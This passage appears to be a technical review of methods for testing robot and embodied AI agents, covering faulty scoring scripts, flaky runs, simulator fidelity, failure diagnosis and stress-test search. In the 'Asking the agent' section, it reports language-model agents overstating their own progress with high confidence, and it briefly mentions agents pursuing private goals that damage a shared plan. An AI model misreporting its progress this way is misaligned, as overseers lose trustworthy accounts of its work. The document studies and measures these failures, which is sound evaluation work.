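A scoring script can accept an incomplete attempt (a phantom success) or reject a correct one (a silent failure). To find such errors, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, had a language model compare each task's instruction with its scoring code, predict where the two would disagree, and build that situation in the simulator. A second model, which never saw the code, then judged from images whether the task had been completed. Across 142 tasks in three benchmarks, they found 61 defects in 49 tasks, of which 40 were phantom successes and 21 were silent failures.

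They then repaired the scripts and rescored the same episodes. Up to 9.1% of a policy's results changed, though the policies' ranking stayed the same. Scores on single tasks changed much more. A policy called X-VLA fell from 95% to 20% at ringing a bell, because the original script had counted episodes where the gripper stopped above the bell without touching it. Another, Evo-1, went from no successes at putting a stapler on a mat to succeeding in most episodes. The original script had failed it when the stapler was a few degrees off an angle that the instruction didn't specify.

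In a test loop, the stapler error would cause the generator to produce more and more tests that trigger it, and a report would then list it as a weakness in placing objects. The bell error would hide a real weakness, and the generator would switch to testing other things. Demonstrations don't expose such errors, because they end in the states that the script's author had in mind. RoboTwin runs a scripted demonstration before every scored episode, and its scripts still had 31 of the 61 defects.

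Many test generators modify existing tests, which can also make the instruction, the scene and the predicate inconsistent with one another. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 22 bugs in seven benchmarks, including LIBERO-PRO. In one of LIBERO-PRO's altered tasks, the instruction is to turn on the stove, but the predicate requires the stove to be off. In another, a kitchen replaces a living room but the objects keep their old coordinates, so they fall from mid-air and bounce off the table. Fixing the bugs raised one policy's success rate on one LIBERO-PRO task by 52.8 percentage points. Such bugs probably don't explain most of the sharp drops in success on tests with moved objects and changed tasks, since GPT-6 Astra later passed 98% of those tests.

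### 97.65% in one simulator, 0 of 68 in another

The interface is harder to audit, and one result may depend on it. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes a tool that searches for the conditions in which robot arms fail. Kim fine-tuned GR00T N1.6, a VLA from NVIDIA, on LIBERO's Spatial suite, where it succeeded in 97.65% of test episodes. The same fine-tuned model failed all 68 industrial pick-and-place scenarios in another simulator, NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, each time by missing the object. Kim lists seven VLAs, counting GR00T with and without the fine-tuning as two, and all of them scored 0%, while a scripted controller scored 100%.

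Chance can't explain this, because 0 successes in 68 attempts puts the success rate below 4.3% with 95% confidence. Kim blames the failures on differences between the simulators in rendering, physics and objects, and concludes that a benchmark score doesn't show that a robot is ready for industrial use. If Kim is right, the policies have a serious weakness.

The other explanation is that the set-up kept the policies from working properly. The fine-tuned GR00T takes images from two cameras, one in front and one on the wrist, but Kim says the simulator supplies images from a single screen-capture camera. The interface also multiplies every model's position outputs by 0.02 m and its rotations by 0.05 radians, although the models come from different training pipelines. Kim suspects a mismatch of scale in one of them, SmolVLA, which collided with something in 66 of 68 scenarios. The scripted controller's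 score of 100% shows that the scenarios are solvable, but it can't settle which explanation is right, because the script uses neither camera images nor rescaled network outputs.

Kim also writes that the camera, instructions and starting conditions stayed fixed between the simulators, but elsewhere lists different camera placements, tables and objects, so several things changed at once. The most informative control would be to run the fine-tuned checkpoint on LIBERO's own tasks through ROBOGATE's interface. A score that stayed near 97% would mean that the interface was sound and the new scenes caused the failure, while a collapse would mean that the interface was at fault. Rebuilding a LIBERO scene in Isaac Sim, with the same cameras and objects, would then separate the effect of the simulator from that of the unfamiliar tasks.

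Without such controls, the result shows that this combination of model, interface and scenes doesn't work, but not why. Kim's company, AgentAI, makes ROBOGATE, and the paper argues that developers need such a tool, which is another reason to want the result repeated independently. An interface fault would be particularly damaging in a test loop, because every test would fail and the generator couldn't use the results to choose the next tests.

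### How many runs a test needs

The same test can end differently from one run to the next. Many policies choose their actions partly at random, and *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names other causes, such as communication delays and variation in a neural network's response time. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator were potentially inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues ran LingBot-VA three times on RoboTwin's can task from largely the same starting scenes, and 15 of the 37 scenes produced both successes and failures.

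If an agent succeeds in a given test with probability *p* and the runs are independent, it succeeds at least once in *n* runs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and every time with probability *p*ⁿ. For three runs:

| Success rate per run | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 27.1% | 0.1% |

An agent that succeeds half the time can therefore look very good or very bad, depending on which column its developers publish. The first column is appropriate when the robot can safely try again, and the second when a single failure could cause harm, such as spilling hot soup on someone.

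Running each test only once also makes chance failures look like weaknesses. Suppose an agent has no particular weakness and a 90% chance of passing each of 100 tests. It will fail about ten, and a generator that treats those failures as weaknesses will base the next round of tests on noise. If the tester reruns only those ten, about nine will pass and the agent will seem to have improved. A sensible procedure is to run every test once, then repeat the failures together with a random sample of the successes.

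A strict rule for confirming failures can also discard real ones. Sorokin and colleagues required the agent to fail five runs out of five. An agent that fails a test 80% of the time would fail all five runs only 33% of the time, so their rule would usually discard that failure. Even a 20% failure rate matters for a robot near people, so it is better to record the rate than to require the agent to fail every run.

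If an agent has 0 failures in 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9%, or about one in seven, at 95% confidence. This limit is the value of *f* that satisfies (1 − *f*)²⁰ = 0.05. If all 20 runs used the same kitchen, the limit applies only to that kitchen, so estimating the failure rate across homes requires new kitchens as well as repeats.

### Simulators, world models and real robots

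A test loop can run in a physics simulator, in a learned world model or on real hardware. A *learned world model* is a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's action, so the policy acts inside a generated video.

| | Physics simulator | Learned world model | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Building scenes, then little per episode | Training data and computing power, then computing power per episode | Hardware, staff, wear and breakages |
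| Speed | Thousands of episodes a day on one computer | Depends on how fast the network generates video | Real time, plus time to reset |
| Resets | Automatic, and exact if the program restores everything | Load the same starting images | By hand or by a second policy, never exact |
| Fidelity | Known equations, but weak on contact, cloth and liquids | Can look realistic, but may break physical laws | Real physics, though only in the scenes tested |
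| Scoring | Predicate reads object positions | Someone or something has to judge the video | Sensors or a judge |

The difference in speed between simulation and real robots matters most when testing runs in a loop. Kim ran 30,000 simulated episodes in under 14 hours on one computer. A real robot running continuously would need about three weeks for the same number, assuming each episode takes one minute including the reset.

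World models don't require building each object by hand, so it is easier to start from a photograph of a real kitchen. But a model trained mainly on successful demonstrations, with few examples of dropped mugs, may show a grasp succeeding when it would really fail. A test generator that searches for failures also pushes the policy toward unusual situations, where the world model has the least training data.

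Simulated scores are useful if they predict real ones, and the evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues tested five policies on RoboTwin's container tasks, before and after correcting the engine, and on three similar tasks with a real two-armed robot:

| Policy | Successes in 30 real trials | Successes in 100 episodes, original engine | Successes in 100 episodes, corrected engine |
|---|---|---|---|
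| LingBot-VA | 24 | 89 | 98 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 23 | 86 | 98 |
| LingBot-VLA | 21 | 82 | 95 |
| HyVLA | 20 | 90 | 94 |
| StarVLA | 10 | 60 | 71 |

With the correction, the engine's rank correlation with the real robot rose from 0.40 to 0.97. This is weak evidence that the correction improved the ranking, because the top four policies are only four successes apart on the real robot, well within chance. HyVLA also succeeded in 196 of 200 further episodes in the corrected engine. Its total of 290 out of 300 puts it ahead of LingBot-VLA, so the order in the corrected engine no longer matches the order on the real robot. The one clear difference between the policies is StarVLA's last place, which the original engine already showed.

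Across eight policies on RoboDojo, simulated and real success rates had a rank correlation of 0.81. Removing the artifacts left the order unchanged. The two rates could still differ widely for individual policies. X-VLA scored 15.8% in simulation and 3.3% on real robots, while InternVLA-A1 scored 2.1% and 7.2%.

So simulation can separate strong policies from weak ones, but its success rates don't carry over directly to real robots. Neither comparison shows whether a particular simulated failure also happens in reality, which matters most for a test loop. The practical answer is to search for failures in simulation, then try a sample of them, along with some successes, on a real robot.

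### Control runs

The first control to run is a scripted solution, which shows that the task is possible and that the predicate can recognise success. Testers should also run a version that stops halfway, which the predicate must reject, and one that finishes in a different but valid way, which it must accept. A failed script doesn't prove that the test is bad. RoboTwin skips any scene in which its own script fails, and on the can task it skipped 22. Sixteen of those contained an artifact, and 13 of the 16 succeeded once the engine separated the objects more slowly. Across all 50 tasks, RoboTwin skipped 968 scenes to obtain 2,060 scored episodes, so testers should record and inspect the skipped scenes.

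Running a known good policy tests the parts of the set-up that the script bypasses. The policy should use the same cameras and command conversion as the target agent, and the tester should already know its success rate on some ordinary tests. The tester repeats those tests with the policy at the start of every round. If the policy normally succeeds 95% of the time, it would fail five or more of 20 episodes by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so a result that bad means something in the set-up has probably changed.

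The third control is to replay each failure using the recorded commands instead of the policy. If the replay ends differently, the record is incomplete. Recording the seed, the number that starts a simulator's random choices, is often not enough. Chen and colleagues found that the same seed in RoboTwin can come with different instructions. Saved states can also be unreliable. In some RoboCasa tasks, reloading a successful state produced a failure because the predicate still used target positions from another scene. Zhou and colleagues had to replay from the first physics step because PhysX can't exactly restore objects that are touching. They also had to restore the gripper commands that RoboTwin's predicate reads. Only 7 of 12 bowl-stacking failures ended as recorded without these commands, compared with all 12 with them.

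An exact replay also reproduces the simulator's faults, so the next step is to change one physics setting or move the scene to a second engine. If the failure disappears, the simulator may have caused it, though an action that barely works can also be sensitive to small changes in physics. Running the policy on the scene several more times then shows how often it fails when it can choose new actions. Exact replay is impossible on a real robot, so testers have to repeat the attempt from a carefully matched starting position instead.

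Only failures that remain after these controls should go back to the generator. The others should go on a separate list for whoever maintains the simulator, the interface or the scoring script. Tests that depend on a known fault should stay out of the testing loop until someone fixes it.

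## Finding out why the agent failed

A failure that remains after those controls is the agent's own. The generator can't use it until someone identifies the cause, because the next tests should target that cause.

Diagnosis involves three separate jobs: detecting that the episode failed, locating the first step that went wrong, and naming the cause. Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *ProTracer*, measured how much they differ in difficulty. They labelled recordings of robot arms with one of ten types of failure and with its onset, the moment after which the attempt never gets back on track. The onset can come well before any visible sign. In one recording the gripper opens too early at 13.7 seconds, and the spill appears at 16.4 seconds. They then had Gemini-3.1-pro, a general-purpose model from Google, diagnose the short episodes:

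| What the model received | Success or failure | Type of failure | Onset within 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video frames | 95.8% | 49.5% | 27.8% |
| Video frames and raw joint and gripper readings | 98.2% | 60.3% | 48.0% |
| ProTracer: frames chosen at changes in movement, readings described in words | 99.3% | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| ProTracer without images | 90.3% | 15.0% | 23.7% |

The onset figure for plain video is low partly because the model saw only one frame per second. Even so, the readings help to time the failure and the images help to identify its type, so a test loop should record both.

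Locating the first wrong step requires a rule, because robots often make mistakes and recover from them. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the earliest error that the robot never fixes. If the robot drops a mug and picks it up again, the drop doesn't count. The paper's simulated household robot failed 81 of 100 episodes. Under this rule, 21.0% of the failures came from planning, 25.9% from driving to a usable position and 53.1% from handling objects. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) uses nearly the same rule for software agents.

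*ReCast* (2026) describes another approach, for software agents: replace one action with a correct one, rerun the episode from there and see whether the outcome changes. But *SIRCA* (2026) points out that outcomes alone often don't show which step introduced an error and which steps passed it on. Suppose the mug robot drives to the wrong cupboard, opens it and puts the mug inside. Correcting its route would make the episode succeed, but so might sending it to the right cupboard just before it lets go of the mug. The tester therefore has to look for the earliest correction that works.

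Attributing each failure to its earliest error also hides later weaknesses. A late step may have few recorded errors only because the robot seldom reaches it. When Wang and colleagues repaired planning and positioning, more episodes reached the later stages, and most of the remaining failures were in handling objects.

### One failed grasp, four possible faults

In the mug example, paired reruns showed that the robot fails when the handle faces the wall. The recording shows the step, in which the fingers reach for the handle and hit the wall. At least four different faults would produce that recording, and each one predicts a different result when the tester changes a single factor:

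| Fault | What went wrong | The one change | Result if this is the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The robot misjudges the gap between handle and wall | Give the wall a contrasting colour | Success rises |
| Planning | It sees that the gap is too narrow but chooses the handle anyway | Add "by the rim" to the instruction | Success rises |
| Grasping | It can't hold a mug by the rim, so it only ever tries the handle | In an easy kitchen, with the handle facing out, add "by the rim" | Success falls |
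| Memory | It picks a good grasp, then loses track of the mug when its arm blocks the camera | Start the arm where it doesn't block the view | Success rises |

If the tester changed the wall colour and the arm's starting position together, a success would fit both perception and memory.

These tests can give misleading results. If the wording of instructions doesn't affect a policy's behaviour, as with several policies on LIBERO-PRO, adding "by the rim" won't affect it either, so the tester first has to check that wording matters. A contrasting wall may also help or hurt performance just because it looks different from the training images. Some failures occur only when two conditions are combined, such as a close wall and dim light. Removing either condition then restores success, even though neither is the sole cause.

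Each version also needs to be run several times. With ten runs of each, a rise from two successes to eight would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, but a rise from two to five could easily happen by chance.

### State checks and failure categories

In a simulator, a program can do much of the work of locating a failure by checking subgoals after every action, such as whether the mug is in the gripper, whether the door is open, and whether the mug is in the cupboard. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such checks to label each action as progress, no change or regression, where regression means that a condition that used to hold no longer does. These checks need few resources and are repeatable, but they cover only the conditions that someone thought to write down, and they show which subgoal failed but not why.

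People can instead sort failures into categories. Dong and colleagues use ten, including wrong object, wrong placement and closing error, each with a rule for when the failure begins. Six annotators spent over 120 hours labelling, and their average pairwise agreement on the category was 0.94. They could agree this closely because the categories describe visible movements. But "closing error" covers a gripper that shut at the wrong moment for any of the four reasons in the mug table, so a test generator can't determine from this label what to vary. A set of categories can also leave out a kind of failure. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026), a study of two-armed tool use, found no earlier diagnosis benchmark with a category for how the two arms relate to each other.

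Juneja and colleagues sorted EnactToM's failures by hand. They read 40 failed episodes and traced 37 of them (93%) to five breakdowns in coordination:

| Breakdown | Failures out of 40 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Broken chain of knowledge | 8 | An agent does the physical job, but the partner who needs to know never finds out |
| Withheld information | 7 | An agent shares a fact only after its partner has acted on a wrong guess |
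| Misallocated messages | 4 | An agent spends its few messages on the wrong partner or on trivia |
| Ignored constraints | No count published | An agent keeps asking a partner to act in a room the partner can't enter |
| Private goals | No count published | An agent damages the shared plan, or reveals its own goal so early that others block it |

With 40 episodes, the true share could be anywhere from about 80% to 98%. The share is also high partly because the benchmark was designed to exclude tasks that agents failed with full information, which removed most of the physical failures. The 93% therefore supports the claim that EnactToM measures coordination, but it is weak evidence of how often household robots in general fail for this reason.

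The categories also don't distinguish an agent that didn't know what its partner needed from one that knew but didn't act on it. Juneja and colleagues tried to separate the two by questioning the agents about each other's knowledge. On the harder half of the benchmark, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of these questions correctly but completed only 6.7% of its runs. They conclude that models can report what others know without using it. That is plausible, but the questions came at the end of each episode, so an agent that answered correctly may have learned the fact too late to use it.

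### Models that watch the video

Real robots often have no program that can read the state of the world, so many teams have a vision-language model judge success from the recording. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested how reliable these judgments are. They collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and 2 simulated, with 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and people staged or edited most of the others. Thirteen models judged from the instruction and images whether each attempt had succeeded.

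The score was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 across the sources. Gemma-4-31B reached 0.75 and GPT-4o 0.69. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated, no model exceeded 0.60. The models tested did not include the strongest of late 2026, which may do better.

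All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from, though the difference was negligible for two. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, it classified all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. The same imbalance affects the 95.8% in Dong and colleagues' results. Their short episodes come from an older benchmark, ViFailback, whose published test set is 89% failures, so always answering "failed" would score close to 89%. On their newer, longer episodes, 57% of which are failures, Gemini-3.1-pro was correct only 67% of the time.

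In a test loop, errors of this size can produce more false failures than real ones. Suppose the mug robot fails 10 of 100 episodes and a video judge is right 77% of the time on both failures and successes. The judge will flag about 8 real failures and 21 successes, so nearly three quarters of the episodes that reach the generator as failures were successes.

The errors may also be biased. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the wrong answers, mostly from Gemma, and noticed that the model tended to assume success when the images were unclear. In one episode the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the empty bowl. They inspected only a small share of the errors, without a fixed protocol, so this is only an impression. A judge with that bias would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real failures, especially slipped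 grasps and parts that stop just short of their target position.

Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome slightly raised Gemini 3 Flash's score, from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 answers but introduced 160 new errors.

### Models that read the log

Language models can also read the written record of an episode, which contains the actions, the observations and, for agents built on language models, the reasoning. Most of the evidence on this comes from software agents. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) warns that language-model judges can be unreliable on long records, and that human labels for the decisive step are expensive and often ambiguous.

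*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B diagnose failures in 1,821 records from agents that act through text, some of them in simulated households. Both models noticed that something was wrong in about 94% of the records, which was easy because the team had selected records that contained failures. Fewer than 30% of their answers also found the right steps and explained the failure correctly. These are 2025 models, and newer ones probably do better. The labels were uncertain, however. Two stronger models annotated the records independently, and their agreement on the kind of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so human experts had to settle the conflicts.

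For drone testing, *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes making such explanations easier to check by tying them to a record of the test run. In this design, a language model turns a developer's request into a scenario, runs it in a simulator and stores a trace that lines up the drone's readings with the wind, satellite signal and other conditions at each moment. Every hypothesis about a failure should cite a time window, events and signals in that trace. Where the evidence is ambiguous, the model should list alternatives, and its follow-up tests should be able to disprove its hypotheses.

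The design is sensible, but nobody has evaluated it yet. The paper describes an early architecture and reports no experiments. Its estimate that automation could cut validation effort by 50% to 80% comes from interviews with practitioners.

A citation also can't establish a cause. In the paper's own example, a drone loses sight of a missing person near dense trees, during a gust of wind and while its satellite signal is weak. The cited time window would be correct whichever of these was the cause. Agrawal and colleagues suggest follow-ups such as stronger gusts, but a drone that lost the person because of the trees might well do so again in stronger wind. It would be more informative to remove one of the three conditions at a time and keep the other two.

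### Profiles of where failure begins

One-factor tests become more informative when the factor is a number that the tester can vary in steps. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, do this for seven sets of driving scenarios and three sets of warehouse-robot scenarios. They call the result a *failure-boundary profile*. It has two curves: *commitment*, the probability that the agent attempts the passage, and *competence*, the probability that it gets through without touching anything. Where outcomes are mixed, they fit each curve with

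*P*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*x* − *x\**)))

where *x* is the measured factor, β is how sharply behaviour changes, and *x\** is the value at which the probability is 50%. (This form is for factors where larger values make the task easier.) Each curve's *x\** is a failure boundary, one for attempting the passage and one for getting through it cleanly.

In one set of scenarios, two parked cars leave a corridor that narrows over 12 steps from 3.64 m to nothing. The car under test is 1.84 m wide, and the four narrowest corridors count as blocked. Each agent drove every width three times:

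| Agent | Usually attempts from | Usually passes cleanly from | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Mean driving score when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 | 39.1 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 | 39.2 |
| BridgeDrive | Every width | 2.90 m | 0 | 36.1 |
| SimLingo | Every width | 3.38 m | 0 | 52.2 |

The driving score, the usual measure in this simulator, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other violations. SimLingo got the highest score in blocked corridors by pushing past the parked cars. The profile separates two faults that the score combines: lacking the skill to get through a gap, and failing to stop when the agent can't get through. TFv6 tries to get through almost exactly when it can, whereas SimLingo and BridgeDrive don't stop when they should, and practice at driving through narrow gaps wouldn't teach them to.

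A similar change in the warehouse was for the worse. In one of three sets of scenarios, the original navigation policy stopped at all 15 blocked gaps but passed cleanly in only 11 of 35 runs at passable gaps. After further training on the other two sets, it passed cleanly in all 35 runs but drove into the obstacle in all 15 blocked runs. A tester who counted only clean passes would have reported a complete success.

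The boundaries are less precise than the table suggests. With three runs per width, TFv6's competence boundary could lie anywhere from 2.59 m to 3.14 m. The boundaries also change between scenes. When street barriers formed the corridor, SimLingo got through the narrowest gap of any agent and HiP-AD needed the widest. Bulat and colleagues also kept the free space constant and changed only the object beside the road. TFv6 refused to pass a vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each, but drove past twelve other objects every time. The object itself probably matters as well as the width, though three runs per object are too few to be sure. All the results come from simulation.

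### Asking the agent

An agent built on a language model can also report on its own performance, and it has access to its full history. EmbodiedMonitor tests whether such reports are reliable. Eight models each attempted 100 household tasks in a simulator that sometimes made a door fail to open or an object slip from the agent's grasp. After each action, the agent reported which requirements it had met, whether the action had helped, how it expected the task to end and how confident it was. A program compared the reports with the simulator's true state.

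Late in the tasks, all eight models overestimated their progress, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. They often reported progress when nothing had changed and failed to notice when they lost progress. One agent dropped a piece of bread, saw its empty hand and concluded with 88% confidence that it had eaten the bread, which lay in full view on the floor. Another picked up a mop, dropped it and reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed.

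An agent's log of its own progress is therefore a poor source for diagnosis, particularly if a second language model treats it as fact. The confidence figures still have some use. For judgements of current progress, a randomly chosen correct report had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time for GPT-6.1 Terra and 63% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 50% by chance. A tester could inspect the steps with the lowest confidence first.

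### How a wrong diagnosis confirms itself

Suppose a language model reads the mug robot's ten failures, notices that several kitchens were dark and attributes the failures to poor vision. The generator then takes the failed kitchens and dims the lights further. In most of them the mug's handle still faces the wall, and the robot fails 60% of such tests regardless of lighting. The robot therefore fails about half of the new low-light tests, compared with 10% of tests overall, which seems to confirm the diagnosis.

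If the team blames the lighting, the generator adds glare, shadows and dark mugs, and the team collects training images in dim kitchens. The robot still reaches for handles that it can't grasp, and nobody writes the tests that would expose the real fault, such as one where a jug's handle is against the wall. The team could easily have checked by running the robot in the same kitchens with the lights on, where it would have failed just as often.

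Software agents provide some evidence that a diagnosis does harm when it finds the right step but explains the mistake wrongly. Huang and colleagues gave agents records of past failures and measured how often they later avoided the same kind of mistake. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided a repeat in 48.5% of cases where the underlying model had found the right step and explained the mistake correctly, and in 39.6% where it had not found the right step. The published totals imply a rate of only about 21% where it had found the right step but explained the mistake wrongly. This is a correlation, and some mistakes may be both hard to explain and hard to avoid. But it fits the mug example, in which a wrong explanation directs effort to the wrong place.

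### Predicting before evolving

The tester should treat the diagnosis as a hypothesis and test it before the generator uses it. The tester first writes down what should happen if the diagnosis is right, what should happen if the main rival explanation is right, and which result would count against the diagnosis. The agent then attempts new tasks, because the diagnosis will naturally fit the failures that suggested it.

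If the planning diagnosis is right for the mug robot, adding "by the rim" should help in new kitchens where the handle faces the wall. The robot normally succeeds in 40% of such kitchens, and the tester expects the new wording to raise this to about 80%. The tester can run 20 new kitchens and accept the prediction if the robot succeeds in at least 13. The chance of reaching 13 would be 2% if the wording made no difference and 97% if the success rate really were 80%. If the rival diagnosis of poor vision is right, dimming the lights should cause failures even when the handle faces out, so the tester also runs kitchens with the handle facing out, first with normal lights and then with dimmed ones.

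Wang and colleagues came close to this procedure. They added a remedy for each kind of failure they had found, such as a check that the robot's base is within reach of the object, but didn't change the policy that moves the robot. Success rose from 19% to 47% on the episodes they had studied. They then froze the design and ran the same tasks with new scenes and starting positions. Success there rose from 18% to 49%, so the gain was not limited to the episodes they had diagnosed. Because the new episodes tested all the remedies together, they don't confirm each cause separately. The original episodes provide better evidence for individual causes, where failures from a badly placed base fell from 11 to 1 and misaligned or empty grasps from 10 to 3.

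If the prediction fails, the tester should keep the failure and record its cause as unknown. The generator can still vary the conditions around the failure, as long as nobody attaches the rejected explanation to the new tests.

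## Searching a space of conditions for the agent's weak points

A diagnosis often identifies conditions that a program can vary, such as the angle of the handle or its distance from the wall. If the tester can list those conditions in advance and set a range for each, every test is a point in a known space, and the generator can search that space for the agent's weak points. The tester can vary friction, mass, lighting and object shape in this way, as well as the wording of an instruction if a language model supplies the variants.

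Testing every point is usually impractical. In ROBOGATE, Kim describes a pick-and-place test by eight conditions, five of them continuous (friction, mass, balance, size and joint error). Combining ten values for each of those five with every option for the other three gives about 19 million tests, which would take about a year to run once each at ROBOGATE's speed. The tester therefore has to choose which points to test, and that choice depends on what they want to find.

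### A small search by hand

Suppose the mug robot has to lift mugs that vary in weight and slipperiness. The tester picks three values of each and runs ten episodes for every combination. In this invented example, each cell gives the number of successes and, in brackets, how common such mugs are in real kitchens.

| Friction | 0.2 kg | 0.6 kg | 1.0 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (rough) | 10 of 10 (40%) | 9 of 10 (18%) | 7 of 10 (2%) |
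| 0.5 | 9 of 10 (20%) | 6 of 10 (12%) | 2 of 10 (2%) |
| 0.2 (slippery) | 4 of 10 (4%) | 1 of 10 (1.5%) | 0 of 10 (0.5%) |

There are at least five things to look for in this table, and they lead to different cells:

| Objective | How to score a setting | What it selects here |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Lowest success rate | Friction 0.2, 1.0 kg (0%) |
| Most probable failure | How common it is × failure rate | Friction 0.5, 0.6 kg (12% × 0.4 = 4.8%) |
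| Failure boundary | Success rate close to 50% | A line that runs between the cells |
| Many different failures | Highest failure rate within each group | For example, one slippery light mug and one rough heavy mug |
| Edge of ability, by learnability | *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate | Friction 0.5, 0.6 kg and friction 0.2, 0.2 kg (both 0.24) |
| Edge of ability, by regret | Best achievable success rate − the agent's | Friction 0.2, 0.6 kg (1 − 0.1 = 0.9) |

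Suppose the tester wants to find the boundary and has 30 episodes left. At friction 0.5, success falls from 6 of 10 at 0.6 kg to 2 of 10 at 1.0 kg, so the tester tries the midpoint, 0.8 kg, and gets 4 of 10. A straight line between the results at 0.6 kg and 0.8 kg crosses 50% at 0.7 kg. At friction 0.8, the robot copes with 1.0 kg, so the tester tries 1.2 kg, gets 4 of 10, and estimates the boundary at about 1.13 kg. At friction 0.2, the robot struggles with the lightest mug tested so far, so the tester tries a 0.1 kg mug, gets 6 of 10, and estimates the boundary at 0.15 kg.

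The three points trace an approximate boundary from light, slippery mugs to heavy, rough ones. The boundary is only approximate because 6 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. The method also assumes that success falls steadily as mugs get heavier, but agents don't always follow such a pattern. When Bulat and colleagues had driving agents turn left across oncoming traffic, several agents collided at wide gaps as well as narrow ones. The boundary for one of them, TFv6, could lie at any gap between 1.5 and 6.6 seconds. A few tests far from the estimated boundary help to detect failures that don't follow the assumed pattern.

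### Why a search for failure alone ends in impossible tests

The worst-case objective selected a setting that no policy could pass. A gripper that holds a mug by friction between two fingers needs 2μ*F* ≥ *mg*, where μ is the friction coefficient, *F* the force each finger applies, *m* the mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The slippery 1 kg mug needs 24.5 newtons per finger. If this gripper can apply only 20, the mug will always slip.

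A search that only minimises the success rate tends to find impossible tests and simulator bugs, because these make the agent fail every time, whereas an agent usually succeeds now and then even where it is weak. Every condition added to the space creates more impossible tests, such as ones where the camera faces the wall or the mug is out of reach.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, describe the same problem in training, where a program generates levels for an agent to learn from. The usual remedy there is to maximise *regret*:

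Regret(θ) = *U*(π\*, θ) − *U*(π, θ)

Here θ is the level, *U* is the average reward, π is the agent's policy, and π\* is the best possible policy for that level. On an impossible level both terms are zero, so the search gains nothing by selecting it.

Nobody knows the best possible policy for most levels, so training methods estimate regret from the agent's own predictions. One common estimate, positive value loss, averages how much better an episode went than the agent had predicted. Another subtracts the predicted result from the best result so far on that level. Rutherford and colleagues checked both on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task, with success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The second estimate did not correlate with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss did a little better, but was so noisy that it often gave high scores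 to levels the agent had already mastered. Regret itself worked well in settings simple enough to compute it. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still chooses training environments by positive value loss.

Rutherford and colleagues propose using learnability instead, which is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of succeeding on a level. Successes give the agent something to learn from, and 1 − *p* is its room to improve. Learnability peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Their method runs the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains on a mixture of those and new random levels before repeating the selection. It beat the regret-based methods in all four test domains.

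Learnability is less suitable for testing because it is zero both for impossible tests and for possible tests that the agent always fails, which may reveal its most serious weaknesses. In the mug table, the slippery 0.6 kg mug has the highest regret, 0.9, but its learnability is only 0.09, the same as in a setting where the robot succeeds nine times in ten.

A tester can often estimate regret more directly than a training program can, by checking whether anything else passes the test. The scripts, people and capable agents that check whether a task is solvable can serve as the reference, and so can a calculation like the one for the gripper. As in the control runs, a failed attempt doesn't prove that the test is bad. In one of Bulat and colleagues' scenarios, a vending machine stuck out into the lane, and the rule-based expert driver hit it in all 36 runs, even though the gap was wide enough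 and another agent, HiP-AD, got through cleanly 20 times. Bulat and colleagues therefore measure each driving gap to certify it as passable or blocked.

### Adaptive stress testing: the most probable failure

Some failures build up over time, such as a mug that slips after several small knocks to the counter. Adaptive stress testing searches for these by choosing a disturbance at every step of the episode. As *Adaptive Stress Testing* points out, some failure is almost always reachable, because an oncoming car could always swerve at the last moment. The method therefore looks for the likeliest sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

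maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … , subject to the episode ending in failure

where *x*ₜ is the disturbance at step *t* and *s*ₜ the state of the world. A reinforcement learning program can optimise this with three rewards. At each step it receives log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ). If the episode ends in failure, it receives a large bonus. If the episode ends without one, it pays a penalty equal to how far the agent was from failing, so that near misses guide the search.

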